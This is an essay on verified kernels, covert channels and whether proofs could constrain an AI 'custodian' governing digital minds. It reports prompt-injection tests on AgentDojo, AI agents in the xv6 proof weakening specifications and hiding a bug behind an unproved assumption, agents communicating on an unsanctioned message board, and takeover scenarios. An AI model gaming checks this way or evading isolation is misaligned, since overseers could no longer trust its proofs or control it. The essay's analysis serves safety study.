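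The labour of writing proofs may soon matter less. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) described proof work on seL4 as largely human-driven. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that by September, AI agents had written most of a 1.6-million-line proof development for another kernel, xv6.

### Leaks found during the proof

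The scheduler was the only part of the kernel whose code Murray and colleagues had to change to fix a leak. They also found several features that leak if partitions use them across a boundary, and they ruled these out by placing conditions on how the machine is set up.

Deleting an object can leak information between partitions, which surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. Suppose only Ada and Ben hold capabilities for an object. When Ada deletes hers, the kernel deletes the object only if Ben's is already gone, so Ada can find out whether he still has it. The spare copies in condition 4 prevent this, because no resident can ever delete the last capability for a shared object. They also mean that a channel between two partitions can't be removed while the machine is running, though two residents who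 fall out could stop using it.

Interrupts leak information between partitions because the kernel does not keep each partition's interrupts separate. Murray and colleagues left this part of seL4 unchanged and required all interrupts except the timer's to be switched off, so device drivers must repeatedly check their devices for events. Drivers on separation kernels commonly work this way already.

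The original scheduler always ran the ready program with the highest priority. It was not designed for isolation, and Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* notes that its decisions leaked information. For example, if one of Ada's programs had a higher priority than Ben's, he could tell from his own delays that she was busy. The new scheduler gives partitions fixed turns in a fixed order and uses priorities only within a partition. Like the memory quotas, fixed turns waste resources. If Ada has nothing to do, the processor sits idle until her turn ends.

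seL4 also offers a kind of message for which the sender has to wait until the receiver is ready. The sender therefore learns something about the receiver. Everyone had expected this leak, and the policy simply counts such a connection as two-way. Murray and colleagues still had to prove that it does not leak to anyone else.

The last group of leaks was harder to see. In several places, the C code made a choice that programs could notice, using internal data that the description did not mention. The description therefore left these choices open, and any of them could have hidden a leak, as with the kernel that gives Ben odd or even blocks depending on what Ada has done. The 23 person-months of work on the description went into settling these choices.

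### Assumptions then and now

In 2013, Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list, which is one important item shorter.

- **Hardware.** The processor works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it. This assumption remains, and no proof about software could remove it. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory is enough to break it.
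- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm processors are in assembly, the language closest to the machine's own instructions. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware. They also manage the processor's caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. The proofs still take all of this on trust.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into its starting state. The team once proved an earlier version correct at the level of its design, but the current proofs begin after these lines have run.
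- **Virtual memory.** The kernel uses the hardware's address translation to separate programs, and the proofs cover this. But address translation also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. For this part, people had to work out by hand which conditions to prove, and Isabelle cannot tell them if they missed one.
- **Direct memory access.** Some devices, such as network cards, can read and write memory without going through the processor, and so without asking the kernel. They must be absent, or someone must prove that their drivers use them safely. Many computers now have hardware that restricts such devices, but seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that no verified version of seL4 takes it into account.
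- **Compiler and linker.** These tools turn C code into the binary, the instructions that the processor actually runs. Where engineers have verified the binary, nobody has to trust them any more.

The last change is especially useful to residents because a compiler can be malicious as well as faulty, and the custodian may well have written the one used on its machines. In a lecture that Heiser cites, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a back door into every operating system it compiles and gives every new compiler the same behavior.

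To check the binary, one tool uses a mathematical model of the processor's instructions to translate the binary into a simple intermediate language, and another tool translates the C code into the same language. Automatic solvers then compare the two versions in small pieces. If every piece matches, the binary does what the C code does, whatever compiler produced it. The C code here is the same mathematical object as in the functional correctness proof, so it doesn't matter if the compiler's developers understood C differently. Because the solvers lie outside Isabelle, the result is not strictly a single Isabelle theorem, although its parts fit together logically (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*).

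In 2013 the timetable was part of the kernel's code and could not change while the machine ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has since built and proved a version that can load new timetables at run time. A machine could give partitions long turns while they start up and short ones later, when they need to respond quickly. The timetable is still public, so residents know when their neighbours run.

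How much protection a resident gets depends on the processor. The table combines the Foundation's list, which dates from before August 2026, with Proofcraft's later announcements.

| Processor | C code correct | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary check listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one board) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes, since August 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | no |
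| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | no |

The 64-bit Arm proof needed new techniques. According to Barry (2026) of Proofcraft, the kernel on this processor manages virtual processors and floating-point units (circuits for arithmetic that can involve fractions), whose contents can stay in physical registers after the kernel switches to another program. The proof has to show that no information from them reaches the next program.

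All these results are for a single processor core. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that verification is in progress for a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Until that work is complete, the theorem covers only residents taking turns on one core, not a multicore server with thousands of minds.

### Three ways a security proof can fail

Murray and colleagues admit that attackers have broken many systems with published security proofs. They say this can happen because the proof is invalid, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the proved property is too weak or doesn't mean what people thought.

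An invalid proof is the least likely of these for seL4. Isabelle's small core checks every step and has also checked many unrelated proofs. Anyone who still has doubts can export the proof and run it through independent checkers, and residents could write their own.

The proofs' assumptions are a weaker point, and in 2026 some of them turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two flaws that reached verified versions of the kernel through code that the proofs assume is correct. One was in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors and affected every earlier version. A program with enough authority over its own memory could use it to crash the whole machine, which on a custodian's machine would stop every resident at once. The Foundation rated the flaw critical, though systems built with its two standard toolkits do not give their components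 that authority over their memory.

The other flaw, rated medium, was in the code that switches between programs on Arm processors when seL4 hosts virtual machines. The kernel didn't save and restore one register properly, so one program could overwrite a value that another was about to read. Murray and colleagues had warned of a very similar problem in 2013. They wrote that if someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching programs, the proof might still hold despite an obvious leak.

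The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. The Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. Neither release mentions an error in code that the proofs do cover. For comparison, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an AI system that found 948 ways for a program on Linux to gain powers it should not have, in a single $1.2 million run. Linux is about two thousand times larger than seL4, so these numbers are little help in judging either team's work. But with that many flaws, a conventional kernel would probably be a poor barrier between residents who are good at finding them. On seL4, those residents would have to look mainly at the hardware and about 1,500 lines of unproved assembly and boot code.

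Whether nonleakage is strong enough depends on what a resident wants. It keeps the contents of Ada's partition secret from Ben, but only against the ways of learning them that the model represents. The model covers memory, registers and the kernel's internal data, but not how long things take. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can close every timing channel on modern commercial hardware. Nonleakage also does not hide that Ada exists, when her turns are or that time is passing.

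The integrity theorem also shows that Ben cannot alter anything of Ada's without a capability. It does not protect her from someone who holds one, so she would want to know who received the capabilities for her mind when the machine was set up.

The proofs only partly cover availability. Most kernels keep a common store of memory for their own use, and a single program can exhaust it. seL4 has no such store. A program that needs the kernel to create something must supply the memory from its own share, so no neighbour can use up Ada's. But Heiser acknowledges in his 2020 paper that the availability proofs do not cover whether things happen on time.

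A newer version of seL4 addresses this by letting the system give each program a strict budget of processor time, such as 2 microseconds in every 10. In June 2026, Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for this version on RISC-V. A separate analysis gives an upper limit on how long the kernel can take to handle any request. Together, these could support a promise that a resident will run at a certain minimum speed. However, whoever configures the machine sets the budgets, and a correct kernel will enforce even a budget of almost nothing.

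### CertiKOS and SeKVM

Two other projects proved things that seL4's proof leaves out. At Yale University, Costanzo, Shao and Gu (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs*, verified a small kernel from the CertiKOS family. Their proof includes the kernel's assembly code, which the seL4 proofs assume is correct. They define what each user can observe, much as the function out does in Goguen and Meseguer's definition, and show that translating the program from C into assembly reveals nothing more. The final theorem is about the assembly code running on a mathematical model of an x86 machine. Like seL4's confidentiality proof, it applies to a single processor.

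SeKVM is a modified version of KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li and colleagues at Columbia University moved everything that protects the virtual machines' data into a small core. They verified only this core and treated the rest of KVM and Linux as a possible attacker. They proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data on hardware with several processors. The proof makes explicit exceptions for intentional data flows, such as a virtual machine sending encrypted data over the network.

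This arrangement resembles a custodian's more than seL4's does, because Linux still manages the machine but cannot read or alter what the virtual machines contain. Linux also controls when each virtual machine runs, so it can stop any of them at any time.

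## Can the proof cover the AI that runs the system?

The people who built seL4 wrote a description of what it should do and proved that the code does it. Nobody could describe a large learned system in the same way. If a custodian resembled today's AI models, its behaviour would depend on billions of numbers that training had set, none of them chosen by an engineer for a stated purpose. None of the proofs in the previous section extends to a program of that kind.

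Engineers could run the custodian above a verified kernel, in its own partition, with no capability that reaches into a resident's partition. The seL4 theorem assumes that every program above the kernel is malicious, so it would hold whatever the custodian wanted and however clever it became. If they instead let the custodian keep its authority over the residents, the guarantee would depend on its conduct, and someone would have to prove that it never misuses its access. That proof would need a definition of misuse as exact as the definition of nonleakage.

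### The program that destroys itself

A machine that runs seL4 passes through both arrangements every time it starts. The initial thread, the program that sets up the partitions, begins with complete authority. Murray and colleagues point out that their theorem applies only once this program has set them up correctly and destroyed itself.

A custodian that did the initial thread's job and then stayed, with its capabilities intact, could still overwrite any resident's memory or give one resident access to another's. The theorem requires that no partition have such powers over another. The engineers could meet this requirement by counting the custodian and all the residents as one partition, but the theorem would then not protect the residents from the custodian or from each other, because it covers only what passes between partitions.

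Residents would also want evidence that the initial thread did its job correctly before it disappeared. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) uses a toolkit called Microkit, which makes this easier to check. The designer writes a file that lists the partitions, the memory each can use and the channels between them. Microkit turns this into a full list of capabilities, and a standard program creates exactly those when the machine starts. Residents could therefore see who would have power over whom before the machine started. They would probably need software to read the list, which runs to 60,207 lines for Alhindi's system of only 22 partitions. Other researchers are still working on a proof that Microkit's start-up code follows the list.

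### What a custodian would have to give up

A custodian without authority over the residents could do much less for them. It could not give a new resident a separate partition, because passing capabilities between partitions would break the conditions of the theorem. It would have to create the new mind from memory it already held, inside its own partition, where it could read everything. Without passing capabilities, it also could not open a channel between two residents who wanted to talk but had none when the machine started. It could not give a struggling resident more processor time either, since no partition may influence the scheduler.

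Giving the custodian an emergency stop button for residents is especially awkward on seL4, because the capability that lets one program stop another also lets it read and change the other's registers. The integrity proof treats whoever holds that capability as having complete control.

Alhindi's system, in which a team of AI agents runs the accounts office of a small firm, has a partial remedy. A simple supervisor program holds the power to stop the agents. One agent can ask the supervisor to stop another but can't do so itself. People have to trust the supervisor, but it is much smaller than an AI model. Alhindi also divides some powers between agents. One can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can pay anyone alone. A custodian could work through similar go-betweens that each accept only a few kinds of request.

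To test such limits, Alhindi used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could use every function, and 7% of the time when it held capabilities only for the functions its task needed. The model still tried to follow many of the hidden instructions and made 2,095 attempts to call functions it had no capability for, but the kernel blocked them all. Alhindi then replaced the model with a hostile script that made every call an attack required. The kernel stopped 73% of the script's attacks. The rest used only functions that the agent was supposed to have, such as a bill-payment function used to pay the attacker.

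A hostile custodian would behave more like the script than like the fooled model. It would also need broader powers than an agent with one task, which would give it more opportunities for misuse. Alhindi's figures come from one fairly weak model, gpt-4o-mini, and the capabilities for each task were chosen with its solution already known. The prototype ran on emulated hardware in a configuration that the seL4 proofs do not cover. The model ran on a remote server, and only the program that carried out its choices ran on seL4.

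Giving up authority also makes repairs harder. Fixing the flaws that the seL4 Foundation announced in 2026 required new kernel code, but once the initial thread has gone, no program on the machine has the authority to replace the kernel, so someone has to restart the machine with new software. The new initial thread then has complete authority, and the machine's storage now holds the residents' saved minds. Whoever chooses the software for the restart briefly has all the power that the custodian gave up, and anyone with physical control of the machine can force a restart.

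A ban on restarts would leave the residents with the kernel's flaws forever. They might instead require a new proof for any new kernel, which they or people they trust would check before the restart. Whether this rule is acceptable to them depends on how long a new proof takes, because they must keep using the faulty kernel until the proof is ready.

### Cheaper proofs

The seL4 proofs took about 30 person-years in all. In 2026, AI agents wrote most of a proof of xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines that universities use for teaching. The proof took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 instructions, half of them no longer than 13 words. They spent less than $3,000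 on AI subscriptions and also rented several servers.

In some ways this proof covers more than seL4's. It includes the assembly code, the boot code, several processor cores, devices that access memory directly, and power failures. It applies to the binary itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, 10 in the kernel and one in a text-search program supplied with it. One of the kernel bugs let a processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program after xv6 had loaded a new one into the same memory.

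However, Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove non-interference, so a program on xv6 might still learn another program's secrets. They also did not prove that the kernel makes progress. Their theorem only limits what xv6 may do, so an xv6 that froze at start-up would satisfy it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for proofs one step at a time. A small language model suggests 128 next steps, Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard the results that won't lead to a proof. The best version proved 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 project, while Sledgehammer, a standard automatic tool for Isabelle, proved 40.3%.

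That percentage counts easy and hard theorems equally. The theorems that the system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the benchmark's human proofs, and its success rate was about 20% on theorems whose human proofs were longer than 10 lines. The model had also learned from about 26,000 other seL4 theorems, and people had written every statement it was asked to prove. Larger models can do more. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general-purpose coding agent completed every proof in some very hard collections about programs that share memory.

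### Choosing what to prove

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is useful. Towards the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that every part was finished, and it replied that one was not. The theorem about surviving crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not show that any saved work would survive. The checker had still accepted the proof. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but the two researchers had not read all of it. With a similar theorem, a custodian could truthfully tell residents that it had proved they were safe in a power cut, even though the proof assumed that every restart would return them to the state they were in when they arrived.

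Agents also changed the problem to make it easier. One agent was verifying a function with a bug it had not noticed, and it altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption that hid the bug. Early in the project, other agents weakened the descriptions of functions until they were easy to prove, leaving some empty. Software can catch some of this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had the checker list every assumption behind the final theorem, and the system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* rejects proofs that skip a step or drop a theorem.

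Someone still has to read the final statement and decide whether it is the right one. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. Those are far fewer lines than the proof's 1.6 million, but the residents would have to read them or find someone other than the custodian to do it.

The description of the hardware also has to be true, and no proof can establish that. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, they had assumed that a disk carries out requests in the order it receives them, but the emulated disk sometimes changed the order. They corrected the model and then had to repair the proof. They also found an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor, in which one core could restore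 access to a page of memory just after another core had cancelled it. AI can write more such tests and run them faster. But tests can't show that a model is correct, so the residents would still be relying on nobody having missed an error.

### Vouching for a successor

The xv6 project also shows how long a new proof takes after a small change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich adapted the proof to new versions of the kernel 26 times. For the 25 changes they could measure, the agents typically needed 35 minutes, and the longest took 12.2 hours. At that speed, a rule against installing unproved kernels need not delay repairs by much.

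A custodian would presumably want to improve itself as well as the kernel. If it has no authority over the residents, it can rewrite itself as often as it likes, because the theorem does not assume that it behaves well. If it keeps its authority, the residents need a promise that covers every later version of the custodian, including versions much cleverer than the one making the promise.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent's properties "tile" if each version passes them on to the next. Suppose a custodian acts only after proving, in some logic T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it has to argue more generally that the successor will act only when T proves an action is safe,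 that whatever T proves is true, and that everything the successor does will therefore be safe.

The problem is the claim that whatever T proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", it can already prove X. To see why, let X be "this update is safe", and suppose T can prove that if it proves X, then X is true.

1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then this update is safe".
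2. Suppose T proves S. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves S. Putting these together, T proves that the update is safe.
3. Because T trusts itself about X, it follows that the update is safe.
4. Steps 2 and 3 can be carried out inside T, which therefore proves "if T proves S, then this update is safe". But that is equivalent to S, so T has proved S.
5. T can check that it has proved S. Together with the result of step 4, this proves that the update is safe.

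The argument holds whatever the update does, so a custodian whose logic trusted itself about all updates could prove any update safe, including one that deleted the residents. A sound logic can trust itself only about updates it can already prove safe without this trust, so the custodian would have to work out its successor's decisions in advance.

The custodian could avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker logic that T can prove reliable. But each later successor would need a weaker logic than the last, and after enough generations there would be little left to reason with. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, looking for ways around this, constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none is weaker than a chosen minimum.

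The same paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent can then judge each conclusion before acting on it. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. For example, a custodian might be allowed to improve the part that makes plans but not change the part that checks and carries them out.

Other replies change the kind of reasoning the agent uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two that remain consistent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They sketch some basic conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility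 (the average value of outcomes, weighted by probability) would keep their properties over time.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers reasoners that weigh arguments and revise their estimates when better ones appear. Such a reasoner might trust itself in a way that a proof system cannot, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it. But it could offer the residents only an estimate of how likely the custodian's successors are to behave, which a later argument might overturn.

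Most of the difficulty disappears when the residents vet each new kernel with an external checker whose logic stays the same across updates. The custodian may write both the kernel and the proof. A kernel does not reason about its successors, so each new proof only has to cover what that kernel's code does, and the hundredth update is no harder to justify than the first. The residents have to trust the checker's logic without a proof in that same logic, but they already accepted that when they accepted the original kernel.

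The obstacle does come back if the residents want a single theorem, proved in advance, that covers all future updates. Its proof would have to go from "the checker has accepted a proof that this kernel is safe" to "this kernel is safe", even for kernels that nobody has written yet. By Löb's theorem, the checker's own logic cannot justify that step for every kernel. A stronger logic might, but then the residents would have to trust it. The same problem arises if the custodian proposes to replace the checker with one that uses a stronger logic, since the old checker can't prove that the new logic is sound. The residents can avoid both problems by keeping the old checker and examining each update when it arrives, but then they can't be sure in advance that every necessary repair will have a proof.

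### Power that nobody uses

A custodian might keep its authority over the residents and never misuse it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people in a similar position are not free. A slave with a kind master may never be given an order, but the master could still interfere at any moment without anyone's permission. Pettit calls this domination, and holds that freedom means not being subject to anyone's power to interfere at will. Like a leak between partitions, domination depends partly on things that could happen but never do, so a record of the slave's life might look just like a free person's.

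Robert Sparrow (2024) applied this idea to AI in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master*. He argues that even a superintelligence that cared about people would be able to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. He compares people in that situation to the pets of kind owners, and concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to pursue that research at all. By this argument, Yudkowsky's Sysop would be a master even if it were friendly.

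Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that the probability of interference is what matters. If a master is almost certain never to interfere, the slave has lost very little freedom, and if interference is likely, older theories of freedom can already explain what is wrong. A resident who accepted this would want good evidence about the custodian's motives and would worry little about its capabilities. Pettit answers that slaves can make interference less likely by flattering their masters, and it would be absurd to say that flattery makes them free. The residents would be even worse off if the custodian could read their minds, because they would have to keep their thoughts flattering as well.

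The best reply to Sparrow comes from Pettit's own theory, which does not count every power as domination. In one of Pettit's examples, you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and ask them to return it only at a day's notice. If you ask for the key tonight and the friend refuses, they interfere with you, but on your terms. A custodian would not be a master if the residents controlled its powers in a similar way. Sparrow could answer that much weaker beings cannot control a superintelligence. This is less obvious when a verified kernel stands between them, because the kernel blocks a forbidden request from the custodian just as it would a resident's. But the kernel protects residents only from powers that the custodian has actually given up, and the custodian may still be able to restart the machine with a different kernel.

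Others would rather not have a single custodian. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare the search for a perfectly benevolent AI to the old question of who should rule, and argue that political philosophy advanced when people asked whether there had to be a single ruler. They argue that anyone able to give the first superintelligence the right goals could also prevent it from taking over, and could then spread the technology among many parties so that AIs with different aims would keep each other in check. Nobody would have to settle what humanity really wants before the technology arrives. This approach requires computers that can withstand attacks by AIs, and the paper names seL4 as the best example of a kernel that seems secure. With many separate custodians, residents might be able to leave one they distrusted.

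Peterson and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the proposal. They agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeover by one AI is more likely than a gradual spread. For advanced nanotechnology, another danger in the paper, they propose a shared defence system in which the parties watch each other and all deploy at the same time. But Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to the risk that one party will be ready first and attack because it fears another is about to. If the system worked, it would effectively have a monopoly of force. If AIs ran such a system, the residents would again be subject to a single power, this time a group whose members might collude.

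Yudkowsky's objection to independent polises also applies. Each smaller custodian would have the same authority over its residents that a single custodian would have over everybody. If one mistreated its residents, the others might never find out, and the victims could leave only if their custodian let them.

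## Which flows can remain after such a proof?

Even if the custodian has given up its authority over the residents and a verified kernel keeps their partitions apart, information can still get from Ada to Ben by routes the proof does not cover. Computer scientists were cataloguing such routes in the early 1970s, about a decade before Goguen and Meseguer defined non-interference.

### The confinement problem

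In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, perhaps to work out a tax bill. Access rules can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it needs the data it has received and may pass them on to its owner. The confinement problem is how to run the program while preventing that leak. Lampson pointed out that a customer who gets a wrong answer has evidence and can ask for compensation, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Ada would be in the customer's position whenever she used a tool that Ben or the custodian had written.

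Lampson described three kinds of channel through which data could escape:

- Storage channels work through something that the operating system stores. The program changes it, and someone outside reads it at once or later. A file is the obvious case, but a lock that stops two programs from using a file at the same time will also do, because whether the file is locked is itself a piece of information.
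- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to have, with extra information hidden in them. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services. If bills have to follow a strict form, each can carry only a few bits or tens of bits.
- Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are effects that nobody intended to carry information. A program that works hard slows down the others on the machine, and they can notice.

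The simplest way to prevent leaks is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson thought this impractical, because the operating system's sharing out of the processor and memory can leak information even if the program makes no calls. A confined program must also keep no memory from one use to the next. A tax calculator can easily meet this rule, but a resident who forgot everything between turns could hardly live a life, so the rule can confine the residents' tools but not the residents themselves.

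Lampson also suggested that the operating system could make a program's visible behaviour follow a pattern chosen by the customer, slowing the program down if necessary. This is close to what designers now call time protection. The less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) renamed the third kind "timing channels", because detecting them generally means watching behaviour over time. "Covert channel" later came to include both storage and timing channels. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) defines a storage channel as one where the replies differ but take the same time, and a timing channel as one where the reply is always the same but the time it takes to arrive varies. The shared pool of memory blocks is a storage channel, because Ben's query returns 9 or 10 depending on what Ada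 has done. If the kernel always reported that a block was free but answered more slowly when Ada was busy, Ben would have a timing channel.

Channels also differ in whether the sender cooperates. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) uses "covert channel" narrowly, for a channel between two conspiring parties, and "side channel" for one through which a victim leaks information just by working normally. Ada has more to fear from side channels, but covert channels also matter to her if one of her tools secretly works for Ben, or if she relies on the policy to stop two neighbours from plotting against her. The paper also warns that an ingenious attacker may find a way to use a covert channel as a side channel.

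Fixing bugs does not remove these channels because, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains, they are typically side effects of trusted software that is working properly. For many years it was unclear whether anyone used them outside the laboratory. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a workshop at which Bob Morris was asked whether any malicious party had tried, and answered only "Yes." In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), although no proof covered the system they were running on.

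### What the model leaves out

Millen learned about covert channels at MITRE, a US research organisation, just after proving that an experimental kernel obeyed the standard access rules of the time. Roughly, these rules stopped programs from reading information above their clearance or writing it to a lower level. The kernel's designer then explained that a program with a high clearance could signal to one with a low clearance by using up the disk quota, which no access rule forbade. The leak was much like the one in the shared pool of blocks, and a proof of non-interference would have failed until someone dealt with it.

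Lampson expected designers to list every channel and block each one, though he admitted that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way" to find them all. A proof of non-interference makes the list unnecessary for channels inside the model. Such a proof led the seL4 team to the leak through deleted objects. But someone still has to think of a channel outside the model before it can be blocked.

The machine with quotas passed all three unwinding checks, but it could still leak information through something the model leaves out. Suppose that the real machine gets warmer when Ada works, and that Ben can read a thermometer. The theorem about the memory blocks is still true, but Ben can tell when she is busy. The method would detect this leak if the engineers added the temperature to the state and to what Ben sees. Local respect would then fail, because Ada's actions change something he can observe.

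Hardware can contain memory that the proof's model lacks. The seL4 proof shows that no part of the machine the kernel touches can serve as a storage channel, but as Ge and colleagues note, it does not exclude channels through parts the kernel does not account for. The uncleared register that Murray and colleagues warned about would be such a part. They also assume that programs can read only the registers and memory pages in the model, and that the machine's set-up prevents partitions from communicating through external devices. If Ada and Ben used the same printer, the proof would not cover anything the printer stored about Ada's last job.

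Most models omit time by design. Landwehr observed that the state-machine models of the period treated every change of state as instantaneous, so they leave out whatever an observer could learn from how long a change takes. The seL4 model includes time only coarsely, through timer interrupts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that timing channels certainly exist in the kernel, for example through shared caches and devices, and through partitions that slightly overrun their turns.

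The machine also draws power, heats up and gives off radio waves. Landwehr placed electromagnetic radiation outside all the models in the survey, and Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, lists power consumption as a covert channel. Measuring these takes instruments, which residents don't have unless the kernel lets them read a sensor. An outsider near the building might have them, and so might a custodian that had given up every capability over the residents but still managed the electricity and cooling. That custodian could watch each processor's power use without making any requests to the kernel, so no theorem about the kernel's replies would apply.

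### Measuring a leak

Moskowitz and Kang argued that practical systems can never be entirely free of covert channels, partly because users want speed and confirmation that their messages have arrived. The seL4 proof later showed that engineers can remove storage channels from a working kernel, at least those its model covers, but they had to give up some speed and some confirmations.

When a leak remains, engineers want to know how much information can get through. They use information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication over noisy lines. Uncertainty about a signal X is its entropy, in bits:

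H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The sum is over every value x that the signal can take, and P(x) is the probability of that value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Let X be what the sender puts in and Y what the receiver gets. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the receiver has seen Y. The channel's capacity is

C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)]

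where the sender chooses how often to use each signal so as to make the difference as large as possible. Shannon showed that, with suitable coding, long messages can get through at any rate below the capacity with as few errors as the two parties want. No coding can do this at a higher rate.

Suppose that Ada's activity gives Ben one yes-or-no signal every 0.1 seconds, and that he misreads 10% of them.

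1. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, which is the best choice here, H(X) is 1 bit.
2. After each signal, Ben has a 90% chance of being right. His remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.
3. The capacity is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits per signal.
4. At ten signals per second, this comes to 5.3 bits per second, or about 21 megabytes in a year.

Noise slows a leak but rarely stops it. If Ben misread 40% of the signals, he could still receive more than a megabyte a year. The capacity reaches zero only at 50%, where his readings are no better than coin tosses. Lampson had similarly pointed out that a program can reliably send information through any nonzero effect on the machine's speed, however small.

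Designers can reduce the capacity by adding noise or slowing each signal, but both methods also slow down honest users. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a database that changes a record only if everyone with a copy agrees. One of these users could signal to the person requesting the change by agreeing or refusing. Adding random refusals makes the signal harder to read, but it also makes honest changes fail more often. With 15 users who each refuse 10% of the time, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt instead of 1, and an honest change takes about 5 attempts on average. At 20%, the capacity falls to 0.03 bits, but an honest change takes about 28 attempts.

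### Military limits and long lives

The best-known limits on leakage come from the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its guideline on covert channels classes a rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Rates below 1 bit per second are acceptable for most uses. Where possible, administrators should be able to audit the use of any channel that could exceed one bit in 10 seconds.

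| Rate | Leak in one year | Leak in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second (auditing advised above this) | 0.4 MB | 0.12 GB |
| 1 bit per second (usually acceptable below this) | 4 MB | 1.2 GB |
| 5.3 bits per second (Ada and Ben) | 21 MB | 6.3 GB |
| 100 bits per second (high above this) | 390 MB | 120 GB |

These limits were a compromise. According to the guideline, slow channels were deeply ingrained in the design of shared computers, and slowing them further could be very expensive. By the end of the century, Millen found it hard to think of 100 bits per second as a high rate, since some nearly unavoidable channels through shared hardware carried thousands.

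Even the lower limit looks too high for residents who live for centuries. One bit per second adds up to about 2,000 pages of plain text a year. Many military secrets lose their value within months or years, when the operation ends or the codes change, but a resident's memories may stay private for as long as the resident lives. A limit on the total leak would suit residents better than a limit on the rate. To lose no more than one megabyte in 300 years, Ada would need to keep the leak below one bit every 20 minutes, which is over a thousand times stricter than the Orange Book's limit.

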